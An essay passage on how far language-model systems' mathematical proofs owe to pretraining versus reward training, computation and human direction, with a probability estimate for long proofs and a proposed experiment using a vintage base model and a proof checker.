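These results refute the claim that a system built on a language model can produce nothing useful beyond its training text. They are weaker evidence about what prediction alone can do, because each also depended on later training, long computation or human direction. Pretraining was still necessary in practice, because a network with random weights would essentially never write a valid proof, so there would be nothing to reward.

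Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reward mainly selects from what the base model can already write, the base model deserves little credit for proofs this long. A 70-page paper like Anthropic's on VP ≠ VNP might contain 50,000 tokens. A model with a 99.9% chance of staying on some correct path at each token would finish the paper about once in 10<sup>22</sup> attempts. The base model could have written the proof only in the sense that it gives the proof a nonzero probability, as it does every text.

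A fairer comparison would give a base model the same proof checker and the same amount of computation as its rewarded version. But a recent base model was probably trained on some text written by other models, which may have learned by reward, so the comparison would still not isolate prediction on human text. Researchers could avoid this problem by starting with a vintage model and rewarding it only for proofs that pass a checker. If it then proved theorems that it had never proved in a very large number of earlier attempts, they could attribute the difference to reward.
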